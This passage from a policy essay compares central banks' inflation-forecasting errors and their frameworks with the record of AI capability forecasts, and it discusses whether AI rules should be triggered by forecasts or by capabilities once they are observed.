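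Consulting more forecasters would not have helped much. The outside forecasters in the table are a large panel, and individual forecasters have historically struggled to beat the panel's average. The panel's errors on UK inflation had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank of England's. Both had missed the same things, including the 520% rise in UK gas prices between the start of 2021 and August 2022. Bernanke concluded that global shocks explained most of the errors and that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

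Some errors came from the assumptions in the forecasts. In February 2021, the Bank of England forecast unemployment on the assumption that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, would expire on schedule. Most people expected an extension, but the bank's conventions did not allow it to assume a policy that the government had not yet announced. The government extended the scheme shortly afterward, and unemployment was lower than the bank had forecast. This kind of error is little evidence of how well the bank understood the labor market, but it shows that a conditional forecast can mislead people who overlook the condition.

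Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the Bank of England's error was 1.23 points one quarter ahead and 4.60 points one year ahead. Part of this difference is automatic, because a forecast of annual inflation made one quarter ahead already includes three quarters of known or nearly known data. The difference is still one more reason to shorten the policy lag.

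All seven central banks in the review, including the Fed, were slow to respond to the inflation. New Zealand and Norway raised rates shortly before the Bank of England did in December 2021. The Fed followed in March 2022 and the ECB in July. A bank that acts on its forecast will still act late if the forecast fails to predict the problem.

### What the ECB added to its forecasts

After these errors, the ECB kept its forecasts but relied on them less. *The ABCs of the ECB's reaction function* (Kamps, 2024) describes the three criteria the bank has used to explain its interest rate decisions since March 2023. They are the inflation outlook, which includes the staff's projections; underlying inflation, the part of today's inflation that is likely to last; and how strongly the bank's past rate changes are affecting lending, spending and prices.

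Kamps, a senior ECB official, explains that policymakers naturally give less weight to the distant future when the economy is hard to interpret. From mid-2022 to September 2023, the ECB's projections showed inflation much closer to the 2% target at the end of the forecast period than halfway through. After repeated forecast errors in the same direction, a projection that inflation would eventually return to target was not very reassuring, but policymakers could check it against underlying inflation.

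But underlying inflation is only partly observed. Its best-known measure, core inflation, leaves out food and energy prices, and ECB staff found that it did not predict overall inflation particularly well. Two other measures did better. One is a statistical estimate of the persistent movement that many prices share. The other, a measure of domestic inflation, leaves out goods and services with a large imported component. In May 2024 these two differed by an exceptionally wide margin. The statistical measure had been close to 2% since the previous autumn, while the domestic one still pointed to persistent inflation. Policymakers who wanted to rely on current data therefore had to make a judgment about the future when they chose which measure to believe.

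### The Fed's promise to wait

In 2020, the Fed moved much further toward acting on observed triggers, largely in response to a false alarm. It raised interest rates in December 2015 because unemployment had fallen to 5%, close to the 4.9% its policymakers thought the economy could sustain, and they expected inflation to follow. Eggertsson and Kohn, in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, call this increase the "mistake of 2015". By July 2019, unemployment was down to 3.7%, inflation was still below target, and the Fed was about to cut rates.

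In September 2020 the Fed's rate-setting committee said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until employment had reached the highest level the committee thought sustainable, and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. The "on track" condition involved a forecast, but the other two required observed results.

Clarida (2021), then the Fed's vice chair, set out the reasoning in *The Federal Reserve's New Framework and Outcome-Based Forward Guidance*. Interest rates had fallen so low around the world that the Fed had little room to cut them in a recession. Inflation would therefore tend to stay below 2%, and people would come to expect this, unless the Fed let it run somewhat above 2% in good times. Estimates of spare capacity had also proved unreliable. Between January 2012 and March 2021, the Fed's policymakers lowered their median estimate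 of sustainable unemployment from 5.5% to 4%. Clarida concluded that once employment had recovered, the Fed should react to inflation data and not tighten only because unemployment had fallen below an estimate of its sustainable rate. His speech cites, among other research, Orphanides and Williams's work on the 1970s.

*Challenges Around the Fed's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation* (English and Sack, 2024) quotes Clarida's 2020 argument that tightening monetary policy on the strength of a model alone was hard to justify. He said that tightening would harm the economy if the model was wrong, and that the Fed could still respond later if the model turned out to be right. People who want to wait for evidence about AI make almost the same argument. Both arguments assume that a later response will still work. English and Sack point out that waiting can let high inflation become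 entrenched if people stop trusting the inflation target and the economy is growing fast.

### What happened when inflation rose

Annual inflation passed the Federal Reserve's 2% target in March 2021 and reached 5% by October. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, a year after inflation passed the target, and inflation peaked at 6.8% that June (Romer and Romer, 2024, *Did the Federal Reserve’s 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*).

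Romer and Romer read the committee's minutes and its leaders' speeches to find out why the Fed had waited. In April 2021, some members praised the guidance for tying policy to observed progress rather than uncertain forecasts, while a couple of others worried that inflation could build up before it was obvious enough to act on. The clearest case came in December 2021, when the committee agreed that inflation had more than met its conditions but left its rate near zero because employment had not yet reached the required level. Most members thought employment could reach that level fairly soon, well before a rate rise could have had much effect. Their median forecast had unemployment falling to 3.5% by the end of 2022 and inflation staying above 2% for several years.

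Romer and Romer conclude that the Fed's 2020 approach slowed its response, mainly because the employment goal was more ambitious but also because the Fed was reluctant to act in advance. They find that the new policy of making up for low inflation did not matter, because inflation rose so fast that its average since August 2020 was soon well above 2%. Eggertsson and Kohn agree that the 2020 approach contributed to the delay, but they put more of the blame on that policy and on the Fed's decision to respond only when employment was too low.

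English and Sack criticize the Fed's 2020 guidance for requiring the economy to meet conditions for both employment and inflation before the Fed raised rates. This set no limit on how high inflation could go while employment fell short. The Fed had set such a limit in December 2012, when it promised low rates while unemployment was above 6.5%, but only as long as it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead. The 2020 guidance did allow the committee to change course if risks emerged, but Romer and Romer note that the committee never used this clause.

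The guidance also brought back the problem Clarida had wanted to avoid. He distrusted estimates of how far unemployment could safely fall, yet the Fed could not raise rates until it decided that employment had reached its maximum. Eggertsson and Kohn observe that this required reading the labor market accurately when that was extremely hard to do. An AI law could have the same flaw if it required both a test showing a dangerous capability and evidence that someone had misused it. The capability could then grow without limit while officials waited for evidence of misuse.

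Eggertsson and Kohn also noticed that almost nobody on the committee dissented after September 2020. They suggest that members may have thought the guidance fixed policy until the economy met the stated conditions, which left little to argue about. An explicit trigger makes a policy more predictable, but it can also discourage officials from asking whether the trigger still makes sense.

### Would acting earlier have helped?

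Employ America, a research and advocacy group that favors full employment, replied to Romer and Romer in 2025, arguing that the Fed's real problem was its forecast. The median Fed policymaker's forecast for core inflation in 2022 was 2.3% in September 2021 and 2.7% that December. Professional forecasters outside the Fed expected 2.2% and then 2.3%. Employ America puts the actual figure at 5.2%. It says the framework let the Fed raise rates before employment had fully recovered if inflation looked dangerous, as Fed chair Jerome Powell had said publicly, but to most forecasters it did not.

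Employ America also doubts that raising rates two or three meetings earlier would have made much difference. The Fed would probably have raised them more slowly afterward, and much of the inflation came from events it could not have foreseen, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The group cites a study in which David Reifschneider found that even aggressive action in mid-2021 would have reduced inflation only modestly while raising unemployment significantly.

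Part of this disagreement is about how long the Fed waited. Employ America mainly compares the actual rate rise with one in December 2021, two meetings earlier. Romer and Romer think that much the same case for acting existed in September and arguably in June, which was six meetings before the actual rise. But the usual estimates of the policy lag support Employ America on the peak in inflation. If a rate rise takes 18 months or more to have its main effect on inflation, one in June 2021 would have had that effect after inflation peaked in June 2022. To prevent the peak, the Fed would have had to act in 2020, when almost nobody saw it coming. An earlier start could still have brought inflation down sooner after the peak.

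The episode is therefore weaker evidence against observed triggers than it first appears. A rule requiring the Fed to start raising rates once annual inflation passed 2% would have triggered an increase in spring 2021, before any of the seven banks in Bernanke's review acted. Forecasts that inflation would soon fade were one reason to hold off, but the Fed was delayed by its decision to wait until observed employment was high enough as well, even after its own forecasts showed that it soon would be. The ECB raised rates later than the Fed, though it faced a different mix of shocks and had set its own conditions.

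Romer and Romer still think that central banks should act on forecasts. They accept that a bank doing this will sometimes act when it should not, but they expect more mistakes from a bank that responds only to current conditions, because its decisions take effect later. The false alarm of 2015 may have done fairly little harm. They note that the Fed's rate did not rise above 1% until June 2017 and that unemployment continued to fall, reaching less than 4%.

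### What the Fed changed in 2025

When the Fed revised its framework in August 2025, it dropped the policy of making up for periods of low inflation and returned to aiming for 2% regardless of past misses. It also removed the statement that it would respond only to shortfalls in employment. When its employment and inflation goals conflict, it now promises to balance them, taking into account how far each measure is from its goal and how long each is likely to take to return.

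The Fed kept part of Clarida's argument, however. Its new statement still says that employment can sometimes exceed the committee's estimate of its maximum without causing inflation, so low unemployment alone does not justify a rate rise. But when Powell announced the changes, he said that acting in advance would probably be right if a tight labor market or anything else threatened price stability. The Fed had returned to acting on forecasts, though with more doubt about its estimate of maximum employment, one of the main estimates behind them.

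English and Sack criticized the 2020 framework for concentrating on the problems of the previous decade, when inflation was too low. The Fed had learned a real lesson from 2015, but the policy it based on that lesson suited only a repeat of the same conditions. Eggertsson and Kohn recommended testing the next framework against many more kinds of scenario. An AI regulator that has just raised a false alarm or responded too late will likewise be tempted to design its policy only for a repeat of that experience.

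### Correcting past misses

Woodford considered the errors of the 1970s in his 2007 article and still recommended forecasting. He argued that a rule that ignores what a central bank can already foresee will do worse than one that uses it sensibly. When an estimate is unreliable, the bank should shrink it toward its normal value. For example, a bank that believed output was 15% below potential but had little confidence in that estimate might act as if the gap were 5%, and a bank with no useful evidence would assume no gap.

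This reduces the damage from a bad estimate but does not stop a biased model from being wrong year after year. To address such errors, Woodford proposed that central banks commit to making up for past misses. If inflation had been above target for a year or two, the bank would aim below target for the next few years. It could do this by announcing a path for the price level as well as an inflation target.

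Suppose the target is 2% a year and prices start at 100. If inflation is 5% for two years, prices reach about 110 instead of the 104 on the target path. The bank would then have to hold inflation to about 0.8% a year for five years to return to the path. The growing gap between prices and the path would force it to tighten, even if it didn't know why its forecasts had been too low and its model kept showing that inflation was about to fall. Firms that expected the correction would also have less reason to raise prices in the meantime.

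Woodford's remedy could put people out of work, because several years of very low inflation may require high interest rates. The Fed adopted only half of the idea in 2020. It promised to follow low inflation with higher inflation, but when a reporter asked in January 2022 whether it would also follow high inflation with lower inflation, Powell said that nothing in the framework called for this. In 2025 the Fed dropped its 2020 promise as well. The remedy therefore remains largely untested in the situation Woodford proposed it for, when forecasts are persistently too low.

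Bernanke suggested a more modest way to learn from errors. He found that the Bank of England tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, and that its staff used judgment to cover up problems in their models. Both habits can hide a change in how the economy works. He recommended that staff regularly point out large errors, separate errors caused by assumptions, such as those about energy prices, from errors caused by the model, and discuss with policymakers whether the model needed a larger change.

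An AI regulator could adopt Bernanke's advice almost unchanged, but only part of Woodford's. It cannot compensate for models that arrived early by making the next ones less capable, but it can decide in advance how a forecast error will change its other forecasts. For example, AI met some biosecurity benchmarks years before experts expected. After an error like that, a regulator could move up its forecast dates for related capabilities unless it had a specific reason not to. It would also have to push dates back after a false alarm, or it would repeat the Fed's mistake of correcting in only one direction.

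### How central banks use forecasts in 2026

The Fed still publishes its policymakers' projections for the economy and interest rates, but its new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted none in June 2026. The other 18 policymakers did, and Warsh encouraged them to continue (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). He has long argued that publishing an expected path for interest rates commits policymakers to it even when the data change. His first policy statement as chair also dropped forward guidance, or official hints about future rates (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*).

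The Fed's June projections showed how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In March, the median policymaker had expected inflation of 2.7% at the end of the year. By June, after a war with Iran had raised fuel prices, the median was 3.6%. Half of those who submitted projections now thought the Fed would need to raise rates in 2026. Warsh said his colleagues would not feel bound by their projections six weeks later.

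The Fed's 2020 guidance was a promise about how it would act, not a forecast, and it discouraged the committee from acting on its own forecasts. Without such promises, the Fed could respond more easily when a forecast changes, but investors and businesses would know less about what to expect. Warsh set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the published projections, and said he would not be surprised to see a new approach by the end of the year. *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) reports that the members of the Fed's new task forces range from academics to chief executives.

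The ECB also avoids committing to future rates. In *The conduct of monetary policy*, Lane (2025), a member of the bank's executive board, explained that it sets rates meeting by meeting and still uses the three criteria from 2023. Its 2025 strategy added that policymakers should consider the risks around the most likely outcome, partly by working through alternative scenarios. For example, when ECB staff projected in September 2025 that inflation would be 1.7% in 2026, Lane listed developments that could push it higher or lower, from a stronger euro to broken supply chains.

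Lane said that research gives no universal answer on how a central bank should respond to such risks. Depending on the circumstances, uncertainty can be a reason to wait or a reason to act immediately, as a kind of insurance. But he distinguished small, temporary departures from the inflation target, which a bank can often ignore, from large, lasting ones, which call for a forceful response before people start to expect them to continue.

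## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

Researchers have scored AI forecasts systematically for only a few years, and most of those forecasts were about test results. Most forecasters underestimated progress, sometimes by years. They predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, but were worse at predicting whether a model would soon help a novice make a biological weapon, which is what a biosecurity regulator would have asked in early 2025.

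### How people forecast AI

The most precise method uses scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the computation and data that go into training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The simplest version is:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the formula and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that these laws had been surprisingly consistent as computation grew by several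 orders of magnitude.

Forecasters extrapolate trends by plotting benchmark scores or time horizons against model release dates and extending the line. This requires no theory of why models improve, but forecasters have to decide which period's trend to extend.

Expert surveys ask researchers for a date or a probability, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

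Superforecasters have a good record on questions about politics and world events but usually know less about AI than experts do. AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on general questions. In summer 2026, a team of professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Manifold and Metaculus, combine the forecasts of many people and react to news faster than an annual survey. On Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work about as well as people, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But each question must have an answer that somebody can check, so platforms tend to define AGI more narrowly than surveys do, which probably makes their dates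 earlier. Markets also work poorly for distant events, because few people want to tie up their money for decades.

### From training loss to a dangerous capability

Regulators can learn little about what a model will be able to do from even a perfect forecast of its loss, partly because steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the model has to get all of them right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. Its success rate rises to 35% at 90% per step, and to 90% at 99% per step. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which some apparent leaps disappeared once researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a smoother measure. A forecaster using the smoother measure might see the leap coming, but the leap in danger could still be real, because somebody trying to build a weapon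 has to complete the whole task.

Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator needs, and people can forecast them fairly well a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

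| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

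Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right. Some forecasters had help, because early results from OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters did not look at the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

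The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it rose too. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but a model could also reach the high rating by meaningfully helping someone with basic training, and they underestimated how soon this would happen.

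A 30% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, so this single question is weak evidence of poor judgment. Forecasters also had to predict both the models' abilities and how OpenAI would rate them. Because OpenAI acted as a precaution, someone could have forecast the abilities perfectly and still gotten the rating wrong. A law triggered by forecasts would have the same problem if it defined a dangerous capability by a developer's own rating.

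### Most forecasters expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest scored tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

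The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84.

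Language models also did much better than forecasters expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these and the olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. These four errors are somewhat weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because the same advances in training can raise all the scores at once.

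These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast of all the forecasters was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. Such programs had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, an AI regulator could reasonably start with the trend and ask experts for specific reasons to depart from it.

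Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025. Even the most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters had only predicted scores of 60% or more by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research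 and Development*.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more next year will guess far too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

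The largest error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, some 28 years earlier, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

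Forecasts made in 2026 have also gone out of date quickly. In April and May, the panel that Todd had joined forecast how capable models would be by the end of the year, measured by the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for year-end was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

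It can also be too early to call a forecast wrong. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, this time at METR's usual 50% success rate, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. Her forecast was higher than the long-run trend implied, which was a little under 20 hours, because she thought progress might be accelerating. By March the best model's estimated horizon had risen from five hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the margin of error on the new estimate was 5 to 66 hours, so the model's true horizon could have been well below her range or well above it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and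 getting harder to measure, which may make her forecast hard to judge even at the end of the year.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too high. People in the AI Digest's survey overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

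The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic overall. Todd suggests that someone would have done pretty well by expecting what they predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months. The record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which by September 2026 had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But its editors choose the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme.

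A small delay in a capability's arrival can matter to a regulator. Suppose a law requires safeguards once a dangerous capability is forecast to arrive within twelve months, and a company's chief executive says one is six months away. If the regulator acts and the capability arrives in 18 months, the law would count this as a false alarm. The safeguards would still be ready in time, so this would be a much less serious mistake than preparing for a capability that never arrives.

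The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding by early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than humans at nearly everything, by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%.

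The scenario allowed about 21 months, from April 2025 to January 2027, for AI to automate coding. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computation and staff to delay automation further. Kokotajlo's own forecast for AGI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues.

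Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and the grades depended on some awkward choices. For example, coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

Later evidence also changed part of the verdict. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario.

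### RAND's ratings of the evidence

Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive. They gave high ratings to investment, the growth of computation, and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. They gave a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws and low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact.

Sarma and colleagues rated how consistent and independent each signal is, and they say explicitly that these ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts a date. For instance, developers have increased the computation behind their largest models about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That is a reliable fact about inputs, but a regulator cannot tell from it when a model will be able to help a novice build a weapon.

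Two of the high ratings look generous by the review's own criteria. Investment is rated highly for independence, but Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere in the review that the companies investing the most also make the boldest forecasts, so the investment and the forecasts may just reinforce each other. The shift toward earlier dates has a similar weakness, because forecasters read the same news and each other's work. Bernanke found that outside forecasters had made almost the same errors as the Bank of England, and agreement among AI forecasters may be just as poor a sign of accuracy.

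Language models drafted most of the RAND review, as its researchers disclose. The researchers directed the work, checked every citation and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist. The review gives no reproducible calculation for its ratings, so they are best read as an informed summary of other people's research.

The argument for the low rating for specific dates is stronger. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet. A forecaster who is very good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may still be bad at predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions, which found that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. Dates also depend heavily on assumptions. In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computation to match the human brain,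 and got a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. Other analysts later put newer trends into similar models and got about 2030.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI, unlike one about the weather, can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that chips were improving at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around the trend, and companies invested to avoid falling behind it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a forecast of rapid AI progress can attract money and talent that speed it up, while a forecast of slow progress can discourage investment or make governments complacent.

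A forecast can prompt regulation that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a regulator expects that next year's models will help novices make pathogens, and orders developers to leave certain biological data out of training. If those models turn out to be harmless, the test results alone cannot show whether the forecast was a false alarm or the order worked.

Central banks have the same problem and partly solve it with conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, so that officials can see how a forecast changes under different policies. The regulator in the example would publish two forecasts before issuing its order, one with the restriction on data and one without. Officials could later compare only one of them with what happened, and they would have little evidence from past AI rules to check the other.

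### Are these forecasts too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers and engineers can base probabilities on thousands of past accidents or on well-tested physics. An AI catastrophe that wiped out humanity would have no precedent, and no accepted theory predicts one. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a person has good judgment about events that have never happened.

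The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people in its tournament were on the settled questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest's survey, where people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. A government therefore cannot simply adopt the long-term risk estimate of the forecasters with the best short-term record.

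A government that refuses to use a number still has to judge the risk, however. An official who decides to do nothing about a possible catastrophe is treating the risk as small enough to ignore. A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a very wide range of probabilities. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting rules, but less helpful for more burdensome ones, which may be justified only if the risk is fairly large.

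Their objection is much weaker against short-range forecasts of capability. If someone predicts next year's score on a hacking benchmark, others can measure the error within a year, compare it with that of a simple trend and look for bias. A trigger based on such a forecast does not require anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities fall somewhere in between. Researchers can determine whether they came true, for example with a laboratory trial like Active Site's, but have done so for very few. The 30% forecast about OpenAI's biological risk rating is one of the few with a known result, and a company's decision partly determined that result. Regulators therefore have little basis yet for saying how accurate such forecasts are, though the evidence does not show that they are useless. Somebody also still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous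 enough to justify a rule, and because that requires a judgment about harm, part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies.

### How AI forecasts compare with inflation forecasts

AI forecasters get feedback often, but on measures that do not last. AI companies sometimes release major models within days of each other, and each release brings new scores. But the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026, so someone forecasting its year-end score could check only one full-year forecast, for 2025, before scores neared the maximum. Forecasters then have to start again on a new test with no past results. By contrast, an economist who has forecast inflation every quarter for ten years can check 40 forecasts against the same kind of index. Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities get even less feedback than those who forecast benchmark scores, because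 a trial with novices takes months.

AI progress may also be less stable than inflation. Inflation forecasts were accurate in the calm years before the pandemic and failed when the economy changed. AI progress has sped up since 2024, and may be speeding up again as AI does more of the research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At those speeds, progress that used to take a year would take four to nine months. Inflation figures are public, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside forecasters cannot check the estimate properly.

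Errors in AI forecasts have at least been fairly consistent in direction. Since 2022, most people outside the AI companies have underestimated AI progress. By contrast, the Fed expected too much inflation in 2015 and too little in 2021, so no single correction would have fixed both errors. AI forecasts may have erred in a different direction before 2022. Open Philanthropy (2023), a research funder that studied forecasts on Metaculus, cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from 2021 that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward expecting faster progress than occurred.

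A regulator who corrects for the recent bias by assuming that capabilities will arrive earlier than forecasters expect could overcorrect, because forecasters also learn from their mistakes. This adjustment would have worked well with forecasts from 2022 or early 2025. But Todd says he had fixed his main errors by the end of 2025, and Cotra had already raised her January 2026 forecast above the long-run trend.

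## How reliably capabilities can be observed

A regulator who waits until a capability is observed still has to infer what a model can do. Evaluators choose a test, try to get the model's best performance on it, interpret the score and report the result, and the regulator often sees only the report. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a capability or suggest one the model doesn't have. Economists can misread current data in the same way, as the Federal Reserve did in the 1970s when it misjudged the output gap, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could sustainably produce.

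Small error rates at each step can combine into a large one overall. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and the evidence has a 90% chance of getting through each of the four steps. If the errors are independent, the regulator finds out 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is an invented figure, and real errors are probably not independent, because a developer with a reason to play down a capability could do so at every step.

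### Choosing the test

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. The figures below are from Kaplan's post, as given in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

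| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that developers can change a model's loss by training it differently or reformatting the test, and that a limit on loss could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so these are mainly arguments against using it alone.

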